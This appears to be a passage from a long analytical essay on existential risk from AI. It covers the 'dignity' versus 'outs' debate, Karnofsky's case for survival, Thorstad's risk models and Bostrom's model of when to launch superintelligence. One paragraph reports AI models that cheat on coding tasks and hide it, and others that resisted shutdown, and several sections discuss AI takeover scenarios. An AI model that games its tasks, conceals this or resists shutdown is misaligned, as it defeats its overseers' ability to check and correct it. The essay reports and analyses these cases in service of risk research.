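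Ladish replied that he didn't know of any outs. He was working on things that an out might require and hoping that he or someone else would find one. Playing to outs might therefore mean spending most of one's time looking for them. The commenter thought Ladish should drop the phrase if his advice was to learn more about the game. In Ladish's version, playing to outs does at least include looking for a way to win. He thought Yudkowsky's constant criticism of plans might discourage people from looking, and a leading alignment researcher had told him that it had damaged their own motivation.

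A defender of dignity answered that people can often tell which of two actions is saner and more careful, even when neither seems to change the chance of survival. A programmer who can't find a bug can still tidy the code, which makes the bug easier to find later. The defender agreed that if there were a known out, playing to it would make more sense.

A more serious worry is that the phrase could encourage drastic or violent plans. Ladish answered that most such plans are stupid and unlikely to work, so they aren't outs. But a failed plan can still do great damage, and doing damage is much easier than solving alignment. As one commenter pointed out, a slogan that helps most readers could still do harm overall if it convinces a few that they must do something terrible. Ladish called the concern legitimate but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing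 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That example isn't very reassuring, since the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

The comparison with games also leaves out the harm that winning can require. In most games the narrowest win is better than the best loss, so a player should take any chance of winning, however small. But even the best available option for human survival may improve the odds too little to justify the harm it does. A commenter noted that a drastic action might be worth a lot of suffering if it raised humanity's chance of survival by 2 percentage points, but not if it raised it by 0.02.

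Finally, a *Magic* player controls their own cards, while many people are trying to save humanity at once. One critic imagined a hundred people outside any single organisation, all playing to different outs and often getting in one another's way. One might campaign to slow AI down while another helps a careful company move faster. Ladish replied that he thought dangerous plans were a smaller problem than people not trying to make good ones, but he didn't explain how a hundred players would coordinate. Dignity points are slightly better here because everyone can add them up on the same scale, but people would still have to agree on which actions earn them.

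### Success without dignity

In a 2023 post called "Success without dignity", Karnofsky disputed that survival was very unlikely. He argued that humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He thought the world was somewhere in the middle of the success curve, where every bit of improvement helps.

In the first stage of his argument, companies build AI systems roughly as capable as people. These might be fairly easy to control, because their training gives them little reason to seek power and because simple precautions, such as training some AI systems to find faults in others, could work against systems that aren't much cleverer than their supervisors. In the second stage, people use these systems to do a huge amount of safety research before much more capable ones arrive. The research might produce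 a cheap method of alignment, or evidence of danger so convincing that governments impose strict rules.

Karnofsky considers three ways this could fail. AI might become superhuman too quickly for anyone to use the interval. Human-level ability might bring dangerous ambitions with it. Or a few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even if well-behaved ones greatly outnumbered them. He gives each a less than 50% chance. Even if each had an independent 50% chance and any one would be fatal, humanity would escape all three 12.5% of the time. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's near-zero estimate must therefore be very confident in at least one of them, or have another reason to expect failure.

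Karnofsky defended the argument again in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. He thought the world was handling AI about as badly as possible, yet he put the chance of a good outcome at about 50% if that continued. He compared it to Covid-19, where much of the policy response made little sense but vaccines arrived quickly and greatly reduced the danger. Interviewer Rob Wiblin objected that humanity would have to get past a series of risks, including misaligned AI and human power grabs. Karnofsky answered that these risks aren't independent, because cooperative human-level AI could help with all the later ones. By then he worked at Anthropic, an AI company that his wife had cofounded, so he had a large financial stake in the industry whose risks he was judging.

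His scenario needs a period when AI is capable enough to study but not capable enough to take over. In 2025 he said this period had lasted two and a half years, since GPT-4, and by late 2026 it has lasted more than three and a half. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research, so the second stage may have begun. But those systems also speed up the development of more capable AI, and the scenario fails if that development outpaces safety research.

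The training assumption looks weaker than it did. The 2023 post described models that learned mostly by predicting text, with only a little reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. By 2025 companies used much more reinforcement learning. Karnofsky was still hopeful, because the training tasks were short and narrow, which gave systems little practice at gathering power. AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That is some reason to doubt that the training tasks are still short, though it doesn't prove that companies train agents on tasks that long.

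Karnofsky also said in 2025 that researchers were looking for ambitious, power-seeking AI and mostly not finding it. He described models that cheat on coding tasks and hide it, and others that took extreme steps to avoid shutdown, though he thought it was unclear what the shutdown behaviour meant or how typical it was. Cheating on a task is very different from trying to take over the world, but it makes a system's work harder to check, and Karnofsky's scenario depends on people getting reliable safety research from such systems.

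He was right to expect little dignity. Governments seemed to take the danger seriously in 2023, but by 2025 even moderate proposals for regulation met fierce opposition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly observes in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, now drive many political decisions.

Many of the community's pessimists are closer to Karnofsky's estimate than to Yudkowsky's. The theme of the December 2025 Secular Solstice in Berkeley, an evening of songs and reflection, was that humanity probably won't make it. In *Little Echo*, Zvi shares that belief but thinks the outcome could easily go either way. At odds like those, people can see that their work matters without measuring it in bits, because one bit can raise the chance of survival by more than ten percentage points.

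### Living with a low estimate

Whether "dignity" or "outs" is the better word depends partly on what keeps people working, and the evidence on that is thin. Ruby, who wrote *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* in 2025, recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan they feel has less than a 70% chance of success. If so, dignity points have an advantage over outs, because someone could have a 70% chance of earning a point even when humanity has only a 3% chance of survival. Ruby remembers the claim from a Facebook thread or a tweet and gives no evidence for the figure. People do start companies and write novels at worse odds, although many may feel more confident than they should. Ruby similarly suspects that people who say humanity has a 3% chance keep their spirits up by treating it as much higher.

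Readers reacted to "Death With Dignity" very differently. One said that adopting it as a goal would feel like giving up, another said it had convinced them to try to solve alignment, and a third was in tears. The MIRI colleague who explained the joke advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. That is sensible because people vary so much, and these examples don't show how common each reaction would be.

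Yudkowsky's advice on effort comes from his own experience. He worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was about 50%, burned himself out to some degree, and by 2022 was trying a little less hard. He didn't regret working that hard, because he thought that was when effort mattered most. The arithmetic of log odds supports this if his estimates were right at both times, because a given gain in log odds raises the probability of survival most when that probability is near 50%. But nobody can work at an emergency pace indefinitely, and people who think they are at the decisive moment may go on thinking so for years.

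Yudkowsky and Ruby largely agree about honesty. Yudkowsky argues that if decent people lie to keep others calm, nobody will believe them when they need to coordinate. He also thinks humanity has a better chance if people can discuss the danger openly, even if some panic. Ruby believes the world is in danger because too many people believe what is convenient, so more comforting falsehoods can't be the solution. Both arguments are plausible, but neither establishes how the public responds to predictions of doom. Amodei thinks some of the loudest warnings of 2023 and 2024 used language that put people off and made a backlash inevitable. He runs an AI company and has an interest in calmer discussion, but he could still be right. People can be honest about a low estimate of humanity's odds without being sensational, and Yudkowsky advised against public displays of despair.

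For private life, Ruby advises accepting painful feelings instead of struggling against them, without accepting the situation that causes them. The advice adapts ideas from acceptance and commitment therapy and related treatments, which psychologists developed for other kinds of distress. Ruby reports that feelings of doom fade sooner this way, but bases this on personal experience, not a trial. One commenter warned that constantly facing the danger could itself become a compulsion, and suggested practising the opposite thought, that the risk is close to zero, for a few minutes at a time. Ruby had recommended a similar exposure treatment for people who can't stop thinking about doom, but one in which they practise the frightening thoughts.

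A low estimate can also be partly the result of a low mood. Ruby thinks that predicting doom can lead to depression, which then makes every prediction gloomier. Ruby is also tempted to settle on near-certain doom, because uncertainty is harder to bear and further bad news would then hurt less. If Ruth's estimate fell from 5% to 1% during a bad month in which she learned nothing new about AI, she should be slow to change her plans.

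In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky described how he copes. He regards going mad at the end of the world as a cliché, he remembers that the end of the world isn't about him, and he simply decides to stay sane. He doubted that these methods would work for almost anyone else. Kaj Sotala commented that avoiding foolish behaviour is only part of the difficulty, and that people who find meaning in leaving something behind may no longer know what a sane life would be if nothing will last. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a collection of advice community members have written for one another, has a similar gap, since its section on despair deals mostly with attitudes rather than what to do.

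Ruby recommends continuing to pursue whatever value is still available. Someone who loses $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire has no reason to burn the last thousand. Ruby distinguishes "harvesting", or enjoying good things now, from "sowing" for the future, and gives three reasons to do some of both. People need rest and pleasure to work well, the future may never come, and those who never enjoy anything may forget what they are trying to save. Only the second reason gets stronger as the odds of survival get worse.

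One reader of "Death With Dignity" went further and thought that if an effort is truly futile, it would be more dignified to spend the remaining time on something else that matters. Yudkowsky and Ruby can both agree about an effort with no chance, but neither believes that humanity's chance is exactly zero. Ruby keeps working for survival because the future could be so large that even a 3% chance of it is worth a great deal. This reasoning depends on survival leading to a long future, and a world dangerous enough to make survival this unlikely might not stay safe for long afterwards.

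## Whether high risk weakens the case for averting extinction

So far *K*, the value of the future if humanity avoids existential catastrophe, has been the same for Ruth and Tom. But if later centuries are as dangerous as this one, surviving this century gains humanity much less time on Ruth's estimate than on Tom's.

Many people who think existential risk is high also think that reducing it has astronomical value, far more than reducing poverty does. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that the first belief usually undermines the second, even though it seems to support it. He accepts his opponents' use of expected value and their assumption that happy future lives make the world better, so they can't answer him by rejecting his ethics.

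### If the danger never falls

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) extends Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski's basic model. The basic model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk, *r*, of existential catastrophe. It treats every such catastrophe as extinction, with nothing of value afterwards.

Call the value of the whole future *W*. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − *r*. If it does, it has the value of the century, *v*, and a future exactly like the one it started with, *W*. So *W* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *W*), which gives

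*W* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4*v*. At 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of survival by *fr*, and survival is worth *v* + *W*, or *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two gives

gain = *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

If every century carries the same extinction risk *r*, and each century humanity survives is worth *v*, then eliminating this century's risk is worth the same whether *r* is high or low. If *r* is 20%, eliminating it this century adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5*v*, a gain of *v*. If *r* is 2%, it adds two points to the chance of a future worth 50*v*, which is also a gain of *v*. A higher risk leaves more to eliminate, but it also lowers the expected value of the future by the same factor. No project that reduces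 only this century's risk can therefore be worth more than one extra century.

The case for averting extinction is even weaker for pessimists if projects remove percentage points of risk rather than a fraction of it. If Ruth's 95% and Tom's 5% apply to every century, surviving this one is worth 1.05*v* to her and 20*v* to him. One percentage point is therefore worth 19 times as much to Tom, although it was worth the same to both when they agreed on *K*. Ruth's view has the same effect as discounting the future by about 3% a year. Economists often use rates of several percent, but Ruth discounts the future because she doubts that later people will exist, not because she thinks they matter less.

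A shorter future reduces the value of projects S and F by the same proportion, so it gives Ruth no reason to switch from S, which multiplies the odds of survival by 1.1, to F, which makes the surviving future 5% better. It does favour projects that do their good soon, such as the health programme that was better than S when humanity had a 1% chance of survival.

Dangers that a project doesn't address have a similar effect. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reworks an estimate by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its starting level. Their most favourable figures assume that this risk is 2% per century and that, without such a catastrophe, a population of ten billion would last for a million years. The programme then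 costs about 12 cents per year of life saved. If other dangers bring the total risk to 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme also works only for this century, the cost is $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100, so on his figures the programme may do less good per dollar than those charities.

### If the danger soon falls

The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that many civilisations might pass through such a period after discovering technologies powerful enough to destroy them.

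In the simplest version, this century has risk *r* and every later century has a much lower risk, *s*. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*s*, so cutting its risk by a fraction *f* gains

*fr* × *v*/*s*.

If *r* is 20% and *s* is 0.1%, eliminating this century's risk gains 0.2 × 1,000*v*, or 200*v*. The two risks no longer cancel, so a higher *r* raises the gain. If *r* were 40%, the gain would be 400*v*.

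The next table shows what project S is worth to Ruth and Tom under three assumptions about later risk. Their estimates for this century stay at 95% and 5%.

| Risk after this century | Value of S to Ruth | Value of S to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0.005*v* | 0.087*v* |
| Unchanged for one more century, then 0.1% | 0.24*v* | 4.1*v* |
| 0.1% from the next century | 4.7*v* | 4.3*v* |

In the last row, Ruth and Tom almost agree about the value of S, even though one thinks doom is nearly certain and the other thinks it unlikely. From the top of Ruth's column to the bottom, the value of S rises almost a thousandfold while her estimate of this century's risk stays the same. So how risk changes over time matters more than how high it is this century. Ruth's p(doom) alone doesn't show whether she should value S at almost nothing or at several centuries of human life.

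The length of the dangerous period matters because humanity has to survive all of it to reach safety. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when each dangerous century has a 20% risk:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
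| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

The paper's text gives 160*v* for two dangerous centuries followed by a 0.1% risk, but its formula gives 16*v*. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, how safe the world is afterwards makes almost no difference, because humanity has almost no chance of surviving that long.

Higher risk also weakens the case once the dangerous period is long enough. With *N* dangerous centuries, each carrying risk *r*, the main part of the gain is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the risk that could be removed this century multiplied by the chance of surviving the others. This is largest when *r* is 1/*N*. If the danger lasts five centuries, for example, the case for cutting this century's risk is strongest at 20% per century and weakens above that.

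Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and the other after a year. The first should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and should try to make their remaining time as happy as possible.

### Growing value and lasting protection

Pessimists might object that later centuries could be worth more than this one, with more people living longer and better lives. Thorstad tries several rates of growth with a constant risk. In linear growth, the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first. In quadratic growth it is worth a hundred times as much, and in cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space in every direction, a thousand times. A project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth then gains:

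| Growth in value | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* |

Growth makes survival more valuable at every level of risk, but it raises that value far more for optimists, because most of the value comes in distant centuries that pessimists don't expect humanity to reach. Exponential growth can make the expected value infinite if it outpaces the risk, but Thorstad thinks exponential growth can't continue indefinitely. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

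All of these curves start slowly, and a sudden jump in value would help pessimists much more. Suppose AI lets humanity settle other star systems soon after this century, so that every later century is worth a billion times as much as this one. Even if the risk stays at 20% per century for ever, eliminating this century's risk would gain about 800 million *v*. At Ruth's 95% it would still gain about 50 million *v*. Reducing risk can therefore have astronomical value without a time of perils, if enough value arrives before the next catastrophe. Thorstad warns that such an expansion would have to begin soon to make much difference, and that demographers expect the human population to shrink.

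A project might also reduce risk for longer than a century. Removing all risk for the next *N* centuries gains only *N* × *v* if the risk then returns to its old level. If a project cuts the risk by a fraction *f* in every future century, the gain is *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*. If the risk starts at 20% per century, a permanent cut of a tenth lowers it to 18% and adds just over half a century's value. A permanent cut of nine-tenths lowers it to 2% and raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 49*v*. Even after such a remarkable reduction, humanity would last only about fifty centuries on average.

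Small reductions in total risk can thus be much harder to achieve than they sound. Bostrom calculated that Earth could support 10¹⁶ more lives over a billion years, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that the cut must be to the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk must average less than two in a million per century. Ord's estimate of the risk over the next hundred years is about 100,000 times higher.

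### Reasons to expect safety

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. The danger might pass if wisdom catches up. Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord, who takes up the idea, explains how gaining wisdom would reduce the risk enough. Greater international unity might help, but at least two countries contain over 15% of the world's population, and many contain at least 5%. If a government that serves 5% of humanity began to serve everyone, it would have at most 20 times as many people to protect, but reducing the risk from 20% to 0.1% means dividing it by 200.

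Counting the people a government protects probably understates how much unity could reduce risk. Two countries may each be racing to build a dangerous technology only because the other is, and a treaty could remove most of the danger at once. But the treaty would have to last, and Thorstad doubts that voters would keep a government in office if it were much more patient than they are.

Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people grow richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Risk might then rise for a while before falling towards zero, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve and some have proposed for pollution. Thorstad thinks this argument is among the best for a time of perils, but he has three doubts. First, the danger in the model comes from consumption, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. Second, safety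 research can be dangerous too, since a country that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it. Third, the result assumes that humanity spends its money well, but each country would prefer others to pay for a benefit that everyone shares.

*Existential Risk and Growth*, a newer version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), partly answers the first doubt. Technological progress can make people willing to pay for safety measures and also bring those measures sooner. If risky technologies already exist, stopping progress isn't safe, because a small risk that never ends will eventually destroy humanity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. But the Kuznets effect in their model still depends on a planner who pays for safety, and real governments may not. Ruth also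 shouldn't take the paper as a reason to hurry AI. Faster progress shortens the time people live with a dangerous technology, but if the main danger comes from building superintelligence for the first time, hurrying may only leave less time to prepare.

Settling space would protect humanity from disasters that strike a single planet. Thorstad replies that such disasters make up a tiny part of the risk. Ord put the risk from natural causes at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six overall. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth would be unlikely to spare a few colonists on Mars. The distances between stars might eventually protect people, but not for thousands of years.

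Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, answers that some settlements might deliberately isolate themselves, and that humanity could still have a long future if only a minority survived. If disasters are independent and each of ten settlements has a 20% chance of destruction per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is about one in ten million. But if there is also a 1% chance per century that something, such as a hostile AI, destroys every settlement, the total risk can't fall below 1%, however many settlements there are.

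The argument that matters most to the rationalist community is that safe superintelligence would end the danger. Thorstad leaves it out of the paper, saying in a footnote that it raises too many questions to address there. In the abstract of the forum version, Thorstad claims only that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak. The omission leaves a large gap, because most of the risk that worries people like Ruth comes from AI.

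That risk might also come only once. Suppose humanity will build superintelligence in the next five centuries, is equally likely to do so in each, and has a 50% chance of surviving the attempt. If there are no other dangers, humanity has a 50% chance of being safe afterwards. But a forecaster today would give a 10% chance of extinction in each of the five centuries, which makes the danger look as if it never declines.

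EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes Carl Shulman's 2022 list of reasons risk might approach zero within a few centuries. Some are about resilience, such as cheap detection and sterilisation to stop pandemics, and local production that can recover when distant suppliers fail. Others depend on AI. Aligned systems could block misaligned ones, and AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman also expects the world to keep changing until it reaches some stable arrangement, and then stay there.

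Unlike the hopes about wisdom, this is a plausible way for extinction risk to become extremely low and stay low. But the resulting world might not be good, because AI police could enforce a dictatorship just as permanently, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. The argument also applies only if humanity survives by building safe superintelligence. If humanity survives because governments ban superintelligence, it will face the same danger again whenever the ban fails.

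### How likely a safe future has to be

Thorstad's 2022 paper calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", while the 2023 version calls the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell (2025) replies in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, so critics have to show that the hypothesis has a negligible probability.

How much a 1% chance of lower risk adds to the value of averting extinction depends on how far the risk would fall. Suppose Ruth and Tom accept a 20% risk this century and are 99% sure that it will never fall. If the remaining 1% is a chance that it falls to 0.1%, abolishing this century's risk is worth 0.99 × *v* + 0.01 × 200*v*, or about 3*v*, which is three times the original figure but not astronomical. If the risk would instead fall to two in a million, abolishing this century's risk is worth about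 1,000*v*. Ruth and Tom would have to give that larger fall a probability of only one in 100,000 for it to add just a single century's worth of value.

Thorstad thinks a probability that low could be reasonable. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism, he says the strong version of the hypothesis requires risk to be very high now, to fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and then to stay low for a million years or more. He thinks anyone who gives this combination a 1% chance needs to argue for that figure, because people can invent endless strange futures and most must have tiny probabilities. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever.

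In the discussion below the post, David Mathers replied that people generally don't want humanity to die, so they may aim for low risk for as long as there are people. There is little reason to think they will always want compulsory carols. A world can also become safe in many ways. Mathers still thought Thorstad might be right about the probability. Chappell complained that Thorstad had mistaken a point about how expected value works for an attempt to establish a particular number, and added that people can reasonably start from different views about what is plausible.

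Chappell is right that "probably false" doesn't settle the matter, and the original paper should have made that clearer. Thorstad has a better point about repeated appeals to small probabilities. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) defends the importance of a future that could hold 10⁵² people. In a passage Thorstad quotes, the blogger says that even a 0.01% chance of that figure being right leaves 10⁴⁸ expected people. But if the case for a project depends on ten doubtful claims, each with a 1% chance of being true given the ones before, the chance that all ten are true is one in 10²⁰. A very large number can remain large after a few such reductions, but not after an unlimited number of them.

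The risk doesn't have to fall suddenly, either. Toby Crisford, a commenter on Chappell's post, first objected that anyone who expects a long future must think extinction absurdly unlikely in distant centuries. Crisford withdrew this after working out that risk only has to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. If it were one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven in the one after, and so on, humanity would have a 4 in 104 chance of surviving a hundred centuries, compared with about one in five billion at a constant 20%. However, if every century is worth *v*, the expected value of the next billion years is only about 58*v*. If the value of each century grows linearly, it is about 40 million *v*. A slow decline in risk can therefore give the future astronomical expected value, but only if later centuries are also worth much more than this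 one.

This could change what Ruth and Tom aim for. Suppose again that they accept a 20% risk this century. If humanity survives it, there is a 1% chance that the risk falls permanently to 0.1% per century and a 99% chance that it never falls. Halving this century's risk would gain about 1.5*v*. A project that raised the chance of lasting safety from 1% to 2%, without making this century any safer, would gain about 8*v*. If they could do only one, they should choose the second. They should aim to reach a world that stays safe, which requires surviving this century but also lowering the risk in later ones.

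People who doubt that such a world is possible may still have good reason to prevent extinction. Thorstad accepts that some projects might be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today. Project S raises the chance of survival by about 0.45 percentage points on either Ruth's or Tom's estimate. If every existential catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive today, that is equivalent to saving 36 million of them. Thorstad uses the charity evaluator GiveWell's figure of $5,000 per life saved with malaria nets. At that rate, saving 36 million people would cost $180 billion. If Project S cost far less than that, it could be an excellent use of money even without a long future for humanity to protect.

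## Whose survival matters, and whether survival would be good

Those 36 million people are all alive today. The larger case for averting extinction also includes people who don't exist yet, and it assumes that a future with people is better than an empty one. Someone can reject that assumption and still dread extinction, because it would kill everyone now living. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, in this case those already alive. Nobody is worse off for never having been born, so on this view it is no loss if future generations never exist.

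### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what this view implies for AI. The paper shocked some readers, who knew him for arguing that the far future matters enormously. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically.

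In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, medicine might hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and let *x* be the chance that launching kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

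(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds unless *x* is above about 97%.

Suppose Ruth's 95% and Tom's 5% are their estimates of *x*. Tom would expect 1,330 more years from an immediate launch. Ruth would expect 70, which is still more than the 40 expected without a launch. If she cared only about the average number of years that living people have left, she would prefer an immediate launch to none, even though she thinks it would almost certainly kill her.

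Her answer depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls from 97% to 33%. It also falls if people care less about distant years. With a discount rate of 3% a year, it is about 44%, and Ruth should refuse.

Bostrom's *x* is the chance of extinction, not of takeover. In the panda case, a misaligned AI keeps humans in captivity. If it gave everyone now alive a long and pleasant life there, then on a person-affecting view the loss of humanity's potential would matter only as far as it made those people's lives worse.

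### From whether to when

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Each year of delay lowers the risk from AI, but about one person in 40 dies while waiting and loses the chance of a much longer life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the cost of another year's delay equals the benefit when

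risk at launch = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

The initial risk doesn't appear in this formula, so Ruth and Tom should accept the same risk at launch. Their estimates affect only how long it takes to reach that level.

| Yearly cut in AI risk | Launch at or below a risk of | Ruth waits | Tom waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | No time | No time |
| 1% | 69% | 31 years | No time |
| 10% | 19% | 15.5 years | No time |
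| 50% | 3.4% | 4.8 years | 7 months |
| 90% | 1.0% | 2 years | 8 months |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, an error that a reader found by redoing the calculation.) Ruth waits longest when safety work is slow but still worth waiting for. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, waiting raises her life expectancy from 70 years to almost 790.

At least in this model, people who repeated the calculation every year wouldn't put off the launch forever, as one reader worried they would. The acceptable risk stays the same while the actual risk keeps falling, so after a year Ruth has one year less to wait.

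Bostrom's more detailed versions assume that safety work goes fastest just after AI becomes capable enough to launch, since researchers can then study the real system and use it to help. On that assumption, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Tests improve the plan if people actually wait when a system fails one.

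For someone who cares only about people now alive, a lower survival estimate usually changes the launch date but not the goal. The exception is a high risk that safety work can't reduce. With a 3% discount rate and no progress on safety, Ruth should never launch, and would do better to seek a longer life through ordinary medicine.

Bostrom openly sets aside future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as digital minds that matter morally and the possibility that we live in a simulation. Nobody controls the launch date in the way he assumes in his model, and an attempted pause might drive AI work underground or into the military, or become permanent. He says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

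### Objections to Bostrom's model

Leaving out future people greatly changes the best time to launch. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, studied the same kind of choice for humanity as a whole. The main risk of waiting is then that something else might destroy humanity first, so the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would add as much to the chance of survival as the other dangers would take away. If those dangers carry a 0.1% risk each year and safety work cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, humanity should launch when the AI risk is about 1%, whereas Bostrom's formula gives 19%. By Binder's rule, Ruth would wait more than 40 years, and even Tom would wait more than 15.

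Binder thought a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept more. Safety research might therefore backfire. If it cuts the risk from 50% to 15%, someone willing to launch at a risk of up to 19% would go ahead, when they might have held back without the research.

Even a little concern for future people changes Bostrom's results. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the launch dates for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the extinction risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. They could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

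The strict person-affecting view is also hard to accept. Another commenter imagined everyone becoming infertile but living happily until they died, and was confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe. On a strict person-affecting view, there is little wrong with it. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than equally about everyone who might ever live. That is true, but most people's concern for the future lies between those extremes, and the recalculated launch dates show that a moderate amount is enough to matter.

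*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* defends giving distant effects little weight. Nobody would start a ruinous war because a calculation promised enormous benefits over the next billion years, and most people are right to distrust such calculations. This is a fair objection to precise claims about the far future, but a weaker one to avoiding extinction, because we can confidently predict that there will be no people after extinction.

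Many people now alive want their children to live well, and many want the world to go on after them. Counting only the years they would live misses these wishes. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how the risks of individual death and extinction affect people's patience, points out that anyone who isn't purely selfish can partly make up for their own death by having children, but that extinction takes this away too. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people want to protect their grandchildren by waiting and young people want to save their grandparents by hurrying. But this can't cancel a wish for humanity to continue, which he told commenters belonged in a separate analysis that he had put off. A person-affecting view that respected people's wishes as well as their wellbeing would have to include that wish.

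The average also doesn't show how the gains differ between people. Under Bostrom's formula, if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone with ten years to live should accept a 48% risk at launch, while someone with sixty years should accept only 13%. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick and poor people have more reason to hurry, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would mean launching earlier.

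That assumes the worst off would get the treatment. One commenter suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might get it. Average life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to about one in 80,000. Only extreme inequality lowers the acceptable risk this much. It would still be 94% if half the world got the treatment, and about 25% if 1% did. Bostrom mentions that some countries and individuals may benefit more than others, but he doesn't address that problem in the paper.

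Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He also guesses that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but it would be strange if most people accepted a risk anywhere near 97%. Bostrom answered a similar complaint on LessWrong by saying that working out the trade-offs can inform a patient's choice without taking it away.

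Haggstrom's worst fear is that policymakers will take the paper literally. A commenter showed how badly the 97% figure could mislead them. Bostrom lets *x* stand for the share of humanity that dies, so killing 97% of people to give the other 3% very long lives would count as breaking even. Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in ways that allowing a risky technology is not, and that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He accepted that people would probably quote the paper carelessly.

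### If AI would carry on without us

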